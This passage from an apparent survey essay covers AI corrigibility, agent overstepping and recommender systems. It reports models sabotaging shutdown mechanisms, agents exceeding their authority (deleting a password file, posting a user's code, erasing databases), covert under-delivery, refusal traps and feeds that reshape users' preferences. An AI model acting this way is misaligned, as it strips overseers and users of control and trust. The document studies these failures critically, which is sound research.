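The off-switch game leaves this option out, because the robot can learn only from her decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

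Making the AI unable to learn doesn't solve the problem. The AI defers because it expects people's behaviour to suit their true preferences, and if it does, the AI can learn those preferences by watching them. If no observation could ever reveal those preferences, the AI has no reason to defer and acts on the average of what people might prefer. The problem can also arise before the AI has finished learning, because an AI that expects to be better informed later has a reason to resist shutdown now.

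Critics at MIRI direct this argument at Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which developed assistance games. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. If the AI is certain that people want paperclips, they could correct its guess about the colour but not the rest of the plan.

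Defenders of assistance games can reply that the problem is misspecification and has little to do with deference, because the paperclip AI has the wrong set of hypotheses. On this view, if the set includes the right utility function, the score of 95 measures what people really want, and an AI that refuses to shut down is serving them better than they could serve themselves.

Arbital accepts much of this. If designers knew how to give an AI a starting point from which it would reliably learn what people value, they could let it improve itself at any speed. But nobody knows how to do that, and people want an off switch in case they get it wrong. The critics are right that uncertainty about preferences can't protect against such mistakes, since it works only if the machine's hypotheses are good. Their argument is weaker for a machine that still has a lot to learn and can't do much without people's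 help. Uncertainty gives such a machine a real reason to accept correction, though it doesn't guarantee that the machine will.

### Choices that people can't make

Benavoli and colleagues point out that a machine might also wrongly distrust people because of how developers collect preferences. Suppose a customer service worker has to say on a form whether it is better to refund a customer immediately or to inspect the returned product first. The immediate refund is kinder and the inspection is cheaper. She may consider neither option better, but she has to pick one. On some days she gives more weight to kindness, and on others to cost.

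A person who has two aims, and no fixed way to trade one off against the other, may reverse her choices. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat the reversals as errors and wrongly judge her irrational. If the robot is also certain of its own estimate of what she wants, it will never defer to her.

Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare two options, and having the machine learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that with a rational person, no other choice then dominates deferring. This is weaker than proving that deferring is best, because the machine may be unable to rank its choices, in which case it takes no action. If the person also makes real mistakes, deferring may still be worse than another choice. Allowing for incomplete preferences removes one mistaken reason for overruling people, but it doesn't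 answer the argument about a machine that has finished learning.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* discusses a different use of incompleteness by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, who would give the machine itself incomplete preferences. If the machine has no preference between shutting down earlier and shutting down later, it has no reason to give anything up to change when it shuts down.

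### A command that outranks everything else

Benavoli and colleagues propose that a machine should shut down when told to and stay on otherwise, regardless of how this affects its other work. This rule doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of what the person wants.

A large bonus for complying isn't enough. A bonus of 101 would outweigh one task worth at most 100, but not ten such tasks, which could be worth 1,000 together. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but it would give every option that complied the same infinite value, so the machine couldn't choose between doing its job well and doing it badly.

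They therefore rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and considers the value of its task only to break ties. Such utilities are "non-Archimedean", meaning that no number of smaller goods adds up to the larger one. Designers would build this ranking in, because a machine might not learn it from people's comparisons. For example, if the data didn't record whether someone had asked for a shutdown, the machine might learn that people generally prefer it to stay on.

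Telling a model to accept shutdown may not work. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though developers intend the system prompt to take priority.

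Strict priority causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a shutdown instruction is clearer than "do not kill", and that engineers can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. But if nearly every action slightly changed the chance of a failed shutdown, a similar problem could arise, with the machine putting all its effort into reducing that chance. Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system, and a coding error could defeat it, as in Carey's example.

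### The guide dog's refusal

Guide dogs learn to refuse some orders. If a handler tells her dog to step into the road when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. The dog refuses because it can see the car, not because it knows better than its handler where she wants to go.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this situation. A leader proposes an action, and a follower either carries it out or refuses, in which case nothing changes. The leader can recognise actions that reach her goal immediately, but only the follower can tell which of the others are harmful. The leader earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 if she comes to harm. The follower earns 1 for refusing a harmful order and loses 1 for refusing a harmless one.

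The follower's best strategy in a single round is to refuse harmful orders and obey all others. In longer games, Hornig and Mirsky argue that if the goal is reachable and both sides play optimally, the leader eventually reaches it. This requires her to keep proposing moves that could lead to the goal. The follower gets no reward for reaching it, so designers could build a follower that deals only with safety. This avoids the problems of inferring the leader's preferences, although someone still has to define harm.

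Longer games also contain what Hornig and Mirsky call safety traps, sets of situations from which no harmless move ever leads to the goal. If the dog and its handler are on a traffic island and the cars never stop, every order to cross is harmful. The dog refuses each one, so the handler stays safe but never gets home. The follower in the game would even prefer to be in a trap, because it earns a point each time it refuses a harmful order. If it instead lost a point for each harmful order it obeyed and earned nothing for refusing, it would no longer have that reason to prefer the trap, but the trap would still exist.

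The dog disobeys only by refusing, while the robots in Milli and colleagues' model replace an order with an action of their own. A refusal leaves the handler free to give another order, and she may know something that the dog doesn't. Letting a machine refuse orders is therefore safer than letting it replace them, provided that doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is always safe in this game, because the surroundings never change and the follower never misjudges a danger. On a real road, a dog that stops halfway across because of one car may leave its handler in the path of another.

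## How much do today's AI agents do without being asked?

An AI agent with access to someone's email can do things nobody asked for, as well as refuse requests. Some initiative is useful. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip doesn't want to approve every click, and the owner of an inbox expects the agent to work out which messages are newsletters. Developers therefore have to decide when filling in details becomes overstepping. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document about how their models should behave, and both use these documents in training.

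### What two developers ask for

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a model should follow the letter and spirit of its instructions, considering the context and the user's likely intentions as well as her literal words. It should assume she wants what an average, reasonable person would want unless it has evidence otherwise, and it should not bother her with trivial questions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

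Even an agent that correctly infers what a user wants needs permission to act on it. OpenAI requires the agent and user to share a clear "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and check with the user. The agent must keep to this scope even if going further seems best for the user. It may propose going further, but it can't do so without approval. For example, if the user is having trouble with a colleague, the agent may suggest what to say but must never write to the colleague on its own initiative.

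OpenAI added these rules in September 2025, after it released an agent for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning a change to the rules on scope.

Anthropic released a document it calls a constitution in January 2026, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). *Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, lists five things for the company's model, Claude, to consider when given a task. The last column applies them to the request "Look through my inbox and suggest what to archive or delete."

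| What to consider | Example in the constitution | In the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several | She wants a list of suggestions |
| Final goals | Point out other bugs in the code, without necessarily fixing them | She wants a usable inbox, so mention the bill she seems to have missed |
| Background desiderata, or unstated standards | Don't switch to another programming language | Keep receipts off the delete list, and keep private mail private |
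| Autonomy | Raise concerns about how she wants a bug fixed, then fix it her way | She decides what to delete |
| Wellbeing | Notice that a user is afraid of losing her job | Notice a run of letters from debt collectors, and consider whether to say anything |

For this request, both documents lead to the same behaviour: the assistant makes a list and leaves the mail alone.

OpenAI's rules and Claude's constitution differ more on one of OpenAI's examples. A user tells her agent to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete six months of old promotional mail. OpenAI wants the agent to reply with a safer plan, which is to show her the newsletters first and to archive the promotions so that she can get them back. An agent that simply carries out her order breaks OpenAI's rules. In the constitution, Askell and Carlsmith also warn against irreversible harm, but they count it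 as a fault when Claude checks in more than a simple task needs. A model following the constitution might reasonably move the promotions to a recoverable folder and tell her afterwards.

OpenAI's limit on scope is also a fixed rule, which neither users nor the developers who build on its models can switch off. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith grant that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away. But rules go wrong in situations their writers didn't foresee, so the constitution keeps firm ones mainly for cases where mistakes would be severe.

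Suppose the assistant finds that a free trial will turn into a $300 subscription at midnight, while the owner is asleep on a plane. Under OpenAI's rule, it can message her but can't cancel the trial. The constitution's advice to point out problems and respect her decisions also favors messaging her, but it could give some support for cancelling if the assistant was sure she would want that. The strict rule may cost her $300, but it lets her predict what the assistant will do with the rest of her mail. The formal models of obedience also suggest that this matters more if agents often misjudge what people want.

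Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. How often agents overstep is therefore a question for experiments.

### Finishing the job and overstepping

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, begin with an almost identical inbox request. Emily asks her agent to suggest which work messages she could archive or delete. It returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. Emily checks and finds she has lost nothing important, so the agent would pass most safety tests, which check for harm. Zhang and colleagues count it as a failure because she had asked for suggestions and kept the decision for herself.

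AuthorizationBench is a benchmark based on 44 documented cases in which a real agent went beyond its instructions. Each case includes the instruction, what would count as finishing the task, and which specific actions were out of scope. Varying the setting, the stakes and the source of temptation produced 286 tasks. In one, a user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult an online forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it oversteps by first posting some of her sensitive code in a forum reply from her account.

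The test environment didn't block out-of-scope actions, but the agents could always finish their tasks without them. The agents could also message a simulated principal, who never gave unprompted warnings but refused any out-of-scope action an agent proposed.

The team ran each task once with every combination of four models, two reasoning effort levels (low and high) and three software harnesses. Agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs across these 24 combinations.

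| Model | Completed the task | Contacted the principal before finishing | Took an out-of-scope action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 43.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 45.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 30.0% | 23.7% |

Of the 24 combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort went out of scope least often, at 10.5%, and GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same harness did so most often, at 26.6%. Across all the combinations, the correlation between how often agents finished and how often they went out of scope was zero.

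More reasoning didn't reliably help. The overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but individual models changed in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5 got worse, from 16.2% to 19.6%. Extra thought can help an agent notice a limit, but it may also lead the agent to find a reason to do more or another place to look. In one run, a user asked for this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps.

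In 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether overstepping would cause direct harm, the agents overstepped almost as often when it would (17.9% of runs) as when it wouldn't (20.8%). The difference could be chance. The type of pressure mattered more. In 87 other pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, compared with 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions or forged approvals in their surroundings. The ordinary pressures included an urgent item next to the one the agent was working on, and a permitted method that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Planted instructions may have had less effect because developers train models to reject them, whereas an urgent email from a colleague contains nothing suspicious.

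Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination. If each run had an independent 19% chance of an overstep, about 47% of these sets of three would contain at least one, but only 24% did. Oversteps are therefore concentrated in particular pairings of agent and task, and an agent that oversteps once is likely to do it again in the same situation. This makes oversteps easier to find in testing, but it also makes rerunning the task a poor remedy.

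### Does asking first prevent oversteps?

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they contacted their principal before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others. Asking may not explain why the first rate is about a third lower, because the agents chose when to ask and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

For example, suppose asking has no effect at all. In half the tasks the limit is easy to notice, so agents overstep only 10% of the time, and they ask a question half the time. In the other half it is hard to notice, so they overstep 30% of the time and ask only 10% of the time. For 100 runs of each kind:

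| Limit | Runs with a question | Oversteps | Runs without | Oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 50 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| Hard to notice | 10 | 3 | 90 | 27 |
| Total | 60 | 8 (13%) | 140 | 32 (23%) |

These invented numbers produce nearly the same gap as the real ones, even though asking has no effect in this example. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, and the odds of an overstep were still 40% lower in runs where the agent asked a question. However, they didn't adjust for how noticeable the limit was in each task.

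The comparison could also understate the benefit of asking in time. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and contacted its principal, but in 214 of those it made contact only after the first overstep, too late for an answer to prevent it. In 2,034 runs, the agent asked something before any overstep, and it overstepped later in only 99 of these (about 5%). That figure overstates the benefit of asking, because an agent that hasn't overstepped by the time it asks has already passed up some chances to do so.

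An experiment could separate these explanations by making agents ask at randomly chosen points. It would also need real people, because the simulated principal always replied and refused every request it should have refused. A real principal may be too busy to reply, or may approve a request without reading it.

### Stated and unstated limits

An agent doesn't need to ask about the limits of a task if it can work them out for itself. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents that write and manage software can do this. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish, two belong to the project, and one looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. In the researchers' illustration, three of the four agents deleted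 the passwords.

While building their tests, the researchers found that stating the user's permissions in the prompt could nearly eliminate the problem. They ran each of 76 scenarios with and without a passage describing what the user had consented to, keeping everything else the same. All these runs used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, which can also run other companies' models.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with the passage | Overstepped without it |
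|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

When the prompt states the limits, an agent only has to compare each action with them; otherwise, it has to infer from the request and the files what the user would mind. The results suggest that these models were much better at comparing than at inferring. A benchmark that states the limits in its prompts can therefore give an agent a perfect score without testing whether it can infer them.

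The size of the effect is less certain. When the researchers also varied the wording, files and distractions across a broader set of scenarios, removing the passage raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points, compared with 17.1 in the smaller set. They treat the larger figure as an upper bound, since it came from scenarios that are especially sensitive to the passage. Results from the smaller set were also unstable. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the passage was 21.1% in one version of the set and 6.6% in another.

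The direction of this result agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that agents rarely notice when nobody has told them a limit. Users should therefore state the dangers they can foresee, but they will foresee only some, for the same reasons that contracts have gaps. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up and has forgotten what is in an old file can't warn the agent about it.

The harness seemed to matter even more. In the main set of 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. The model also completed slightly more tasks in OpenHands, so asking first didn't obviously get in the way. These runs had the harnesses' permission checks switched off, so the 27.7% rate doesn't apply to someone who approves each risky command in Claude Code.

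A follow-up, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder to credit OpenHands itself. It found overstepping in 19.5% of 10,000 runs, using a method that repeatedly tested the kinds of scenario that had already provoked it. OpenHands running the newer model GLM-5 had the highest rate of any model and harness combination, at 57.2%. In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands and the two other harnesses all averaged between 18% and 20%. The same harness can evidently be the safest in one test and the worst in another, so a company choosing an agent would learn more by testing its own combination on its own kind of work.

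### How often does this happen in ordinary use?

Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them, but this would follow only if the tasks were like those in their benchmark, AuthorizationBench. Every task in the benchmark is based on a real case in which an agent overstepped, and contains something that might lead an agent to overstep again. Most requests to summarise a document or find a restaurant probably contain nothing like that.

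Suppose that one ordinary request in 50 tempts an agent to overstep. If agents overstep in 19.2% of those and never in the rest, the overall rate is about 0.4%, or one request in 260. A person who delegates 20 tasks a day would run into an overstep about every 13 days. If one request in ten were tempting, it would be every two or three days. Nobody has a good estimate of how many requests are tempting, so the benchmark figures can't be converted into a rate for daily life.

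In some ways the tests may be too lenient. AuthorizationBench counts only out-of-scope actions that were listed in advance, so an agent could do something else it shouldn't and still pass. It also stops each run after about five minutes, but an agent that works for days has many more chances to overstep. To measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use, researchers would need to take a random sample of real requests and ask the people who made them which actions they had meant to allow.

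Tempting cases are still well suited to other purposes. Giving two models the same tasks can reveal a difference between them even if the tasks are unusual, just as a crash test can compare cars without showing how often they crash. Paired scenarios can also isolate a cause, such as a missing statement of consent. Rare situations deserve attention too if one mistake is harmful enough. Qu and colleagues mention a Replit coding agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and another, in the code editor Cursor, that erased the live database of the company PocketOS and its backup in 2026.

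### Summer Yue's inbox

Those reports show that serious oversteps happen outside the laboratory. The case of Summer Yue, the Meta director whose assistant deleted mail without waiting for her answer, gives some idea of how they can happen. In February 2026 she had told the agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, to do nothing until she approved. She wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

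The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was much larger, so the agent had to compress its record of the conversation to make room. She believed the compression had removed her instruction to wait.

If she was right, the agent lost a limit she had stated, rather than misjudging an unstated one. Stating the limit is what the experiments with consent passages would recommend. But an instruction works only while it remains in the model's context, and the biggest jobs, where a mistake does the most damage, are also the most likely to push it out. Zhang and colleagues include this among the pressures in AuthorizationBench, where a large volume of ordinary material blurs or displaces an early detail.

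The remedy is to keep important limits outside the conversation. If Yue's email account had let the agent read and label messages but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm. In its rules on scope, OpenAI similarly recommends putting the agreed limits in a structured record, with entries such as the permitted tools and the maximum cost, so that the surrounding software can enforce them. Each scope should also have a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. Carey's argument for a shutdown mechanism that doesn't rely on the machine's own reasoning also applies, since Yue needed a stop button on her phone that would work regardless of what the agent had forgotten.

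Fixed permissions are cruder than instructions, though. An owner who wants the agent to delete newsletters but not receipts has to give it permission to delete messages and rely on its judgement to tell them apart. She can reduce the risk by letting it move messages to a folder that empties only after 30 days.

### Doing less than asked

An agent can also depart from its instructions by doing less than it was asked to and not saying so. Suppose the owner of the inbox asks for suggestions about all nine thousand messages. If her assistant reads only the newest thousand but presents its list as complete, she would have no reason to check the other eight thousand.

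When an agent oversteps or quietly under-delivers, it substitutes its own judgement for its principal's decision without giving her a chance to object. Under-delivery may be harder to catch. Emily could see that messages were gone from her mailbox, but someone who receives poor work can't easily tell whether the agent held back or the task was hard.

Both developers' documents rule this out. OpenAI tells a model to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. Askell and Carlsmith address the deliberate version directly. They say Claude may decline all or part of a task and keep its reasons to itself, but must make clear that it isn't helping fully, which they call being a "transparent conscientious objector". Suppose a landlord asks an assistant to write letters evicting his tenants, and it has qualms. If it refuses, he can write them himself or find a lawyer. If it instead writes weak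 letters and presents them as its best work, he may rely on them in court.

Training that only punished agents for overstepping could reward them for doing as little as possible, so developers also have to measure whether the agent did the work. In AuthorizationBench, agents stayed within scope but failed to finish the task in 6.3% of runs. A test that checked only for overstepping would have passed all of those runs.

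### The cost of asking too often

An agent could avoid most oversteps by checking every step with its user, but she would then be doing much of the work herself. Weighing whether each question is worth her time also misses how questions add up. Too many can make an agent less safe as well as more annoying. OpenAI warns that frequent confirmations for trivial actions could teach users to approve everything automatically. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times during a clean-up, and only the thirty-first request is dangerous. By then the user may be tapping "yes" without reading, whereas she would probably have looked at that request if it had been the only one.

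Agents that ask more often do not always overstep less. In AuthorizationBench, GLM 5.3 contacted its principal in 30% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8%, yet GLM 5.3 overstepped more. An agent can ask about something harmless and then overstep elsewhere.

An agent can interrupt its user less often by combining its questions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent sends her one message with its assumptions about the flights, hotel and transfers, a budget of $4,000, and a promise to finish within 24 hours. She can correct any of these and approve the rest together. Trinh and colleagues found that many gaps appear only after the work has begun, so one message can't cover everything. When a new gap appears, the agent can usually choose an option that she could reverse, and interrupt her again only if there isn't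 one.

Agents can often stay within scope without asking any questions. Even in AuthorizationBench's tempting tasks, agents that didn't consult their principal before finishing kept to their instructions 78% of the time. The owner of the inbox asked for suggestions, so an assistant that makes the list and then stops has done what she wanted without interrupting her. It has a better reason to ask once she replies "Looks good" to the list, because she might mean that it should go ahead or only that she likes the list.

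## Do recommenders learn what people want or only what they click?

The recommender systems that choose people's videos, songs and posts learn mostly from what people do with the items they see. An assistant can ask when it isn't sure what "Looks good" means, but recommenders rarely do, because they handle far too many items to ask about each one.

### Borrowing from other people's ratings

Collaborative filtering predicts what one person will like from what many other people liked. It doesn't need to know anything about the items themselves. Suppose three people have rated some television programmes out of five:

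| | Baking contest | Football highlights | Stadium food tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Cara | 1 | 4 | ? |

A method called matrix factorisation fills the gap by giving every person and every programme a short list of numbers, known as a vector. To predict a rating, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. These vectors fit all eight known ratings exactly:

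| Person | Vector | Programme | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (4, 2) | Baking contest | (1, 0) |
| Ben | (2, 4) | Football highlights | (0, 1) |
| Cara | (1, 4) | Stadium food tour | (1, 0.5) |

Ana's predicted rating for the food tour is 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, which is what she gave it. Cara's is 1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.

The first number looks like an interest in food and the second like an interest in sport, but nobody gave the system those categories. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them to reduce the total of (actual rating − predicted rating)² over the ratings it has. If Cara watches the food tour and gives it a 5, the prediction of 3 was 2 too low. Adjusting only her vector, with a step size of 0.1, changes it from (1, 4) to (1.2, 4.1) and raises the prediction to 3.25. On a real service, the table has millions of rows and is nearly empty because people rate only a small fraction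 of the products, as *Learning Distributed Representations from Reviews for Collaborative Filtering* (2018) notes.

The method can find patterns that no single person's history contains. But a new user has no ratings and so no useful vector, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Users also can't read or correct their vectors. If Cara loses interest in football, she has to watch other things for long enough to change her vector.

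### Ranking by predicted actions

Few people rate the posts in a social media feed, so the feed predicts actions instead. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A feed then has to combine its predictions into a single order, and the usual way is a weighted sum:

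score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(linger) + …

Here are two posts, with invented probabilities and weights:

| Post | Like | Reply | Linger | Score, all weights 1 | Score, replies weighted 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| An insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 6% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.75 |

Both columns use the same predictions, which could be perfectly accurate. The order changes because someone at the company decided that a reply is worth ten likes. That decision is a judgment about what people value, and the formula gives a furious reply the same weight as a friendly one.

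People who know that a feed learns from them may also act in ways meant to train it. Someone might skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want many similar ones, or click "like" on a dull video to support its creator. A system that took either action as a direct sign of her tastes would get them wrong.

### When more use means less value

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that feeds would still be bad even if companies cared only about users' happiness. They therefore think it isn't enough to blame bad feeds, as people often do, on companies that earn money from attention and don't care whether users are happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

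In their model, a user has an impulsive side, "system 1", and a reflective side, "system 2", whose judgement counts as what she really wants. A visit to a video app goes like this:

1. She watches a video. Afterwards, with probability q, she still wants more. Otherwise she has had enough, and further videos are worth nothing to her.
2. With probability p, the video appealed to her impulsive side, and she goes on to the next one without deciding anything.
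3. If it didn't, her reflective side decides, and she leaves if she has had enough.

She also decides beforehand whether to open the app at all, and she knows her own habits. Let v be the average value of a video she wants, measured so that the time it takes is worth 1 to her elsewhere. These rules then give

value of a visit = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

She watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average before she has had enough, and gains v − 1 from each. She then watches another p/(1 − p) on impulse, and each of those costs her 1. With v = 1.5 and q = 0.9:

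| Impulse, p | Videos she wanted | Extra videos | Total watched | Value of the visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | −4 |

A company that tested increasingly compulsive videos would see viewing climb from 10 videos to 14 and take this as good news. Once p passed about 0.83, visiting would no longer be worthwhile for her, and she would delete the app. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the people who quit "cold turkey" are often the heaviest users.

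Longer visits can also be a good sign. Suppose p stays at 0.5 and the company finds more interesting videos, so she wants 13 on average instead of 10. She again watches 14, but now the visit is worth 5.5 to her instead of 1. The viewing figures are identical in the two cases, so the company needs other evidence to tell them apart. Asking a few users whether they were glad they stayed might be enough.

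The model assumes that the reflective side is always right. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, and behaviour can't confirm it. It is easy to accept when someone is still scrolling at three in the morning, but harder when someone thinks she ought to prefer documentaries and enjoys a silly comedy much more.

### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's feed differs from what its users would choose on reflection. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person and covered the screen so that participants couldn't see the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all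 of these tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

The comparison with the chronological feed matters because people choose whom to follow, and someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets whatever the algorithm does. The table shows the difference the algorithm made in standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers varied. A difference of 0.47 would move a tweet from the 50th percentile of the chronological feed to about the 68th.

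| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness afterwards | +0.12 |
| "Do you want to see tweets like this?" | +0.06 |
| The same question, political tweets only | −0.18 |

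Participants liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but it picked angrier political tweets, which they wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so a company that looked only at time spent would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets, around twenty for each person. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed had less anger, sadness and partisanship than the algorithm's, and more happiness.

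It also had a drawback, because nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same, which suggests that readers don't much mind insults aimed at other people. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no more one-sided than the others. But that rule adds a judgement about what is good for public life that wasn't in the participants' answers.

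The third feed was an exploratory test with very few tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, whereas a platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other political side. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The study looked at each feed at only one moment, and the site's name and its owner's priorities have since changed. The gap between what people spend time on and what they say they want is probably the study's most durable finding, because it doesn't depend on the details of one ranking formula.

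### Changing the preference instead of serving it

A feed can change what a person wants, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Standard reinforcement learning uses one reward function, R, to evaluate every step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces R with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ represents what the person currently wants. The system's actions can change θ, and the same event may be good under one θ and bad under another.

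For example, suppose a woman enjoys woodworking videos, worth 3 a day to her, and dislikes conspiracy videos, worth −1. If the app shows her conspiracy videos for three days, she starts to believe them. From then on they are worth 5 a day. Over ten days, the app could show her only woodworking or only conspiracies:

| Whose wants count | Woodworking | Conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Each day by what she wants that day | 30 | 32 |
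| Every day by what she wanted at the start | 30 | −10 |
| Every day by what she wants at the end | 30 | 50 |

A system that adds up each day's satisfaction will convert her, and it would find this strategy by trial and error without anyone intending it. If the plan covers only seven days, the same sum favours woodworking, by 21 to 17, because there isn't enough time to make up for the satisfaction lost while changing her. In this example, the incentive to manipulate comes from training the feed to maximise users' long-term satisfaction, even though that seems like a cure for clickbait.

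Judging by her starting wants gives the right answer in this case, but in others it would be stifling. Growing to love jazz after disliking it would count as a failure, and so would most of education. An app also couldn't avoid all influence on her unless it showed her nothing. The 2024 work compares eight natural definitions of alignment for people whose wants can change, and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to use.

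There is much less evidence about how strongly real feeds change what people want. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that changed users' feeds and found no significant effect on political hostility after two weeks to three months. Those experiments couldn't detect slower changes, such as writers learning to produce whatever the algorithm rewards, or users gradually following the accounts it shows them.

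### Preferences in words

If people could tell a recommender what they want, it wouldn't have to rely on their clicks. Researchers have therefore tried giving language models a written description of a person's tastes, instead of a vector representing those tastes or alongside it.

Descriptions are most useful when the system knows little else. Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, compared language models with collaborative filtering for users with little data. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026), predictions from people's free-form descriptions were substantially better than collaborative filtering for new users, and remained competitive as their histories grew. Combining text with the table of past interactions gave the best results.

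A sentence can do so well because people like things for their features. "I like slow crime dramas set in cold places" covers programmes that a viewer has never heard of, and a language model can already identify them. Collaborative filtering would first need a record of her watching several of them. It works better when the pattern is one that nobody would think to mention. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) notes that no individual can supply crowd information such as "users who bought X also bought Y". However, only the viewer can combine her activity from all the services she uses.

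Spotify uses written profiles for millions of listeners. In *Textual User Taste*, Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues (2026) describe how a language model turns a summary of someone's listening into short passages on her taste in music, podcasts and audiobooks, and on when she listens. She can read the profile and add a note such as "more jazz", which the system uses the next time it writes the profile. It keeps notes separate from observed behaviour so that the model can distinguish what she said from what it inferred.

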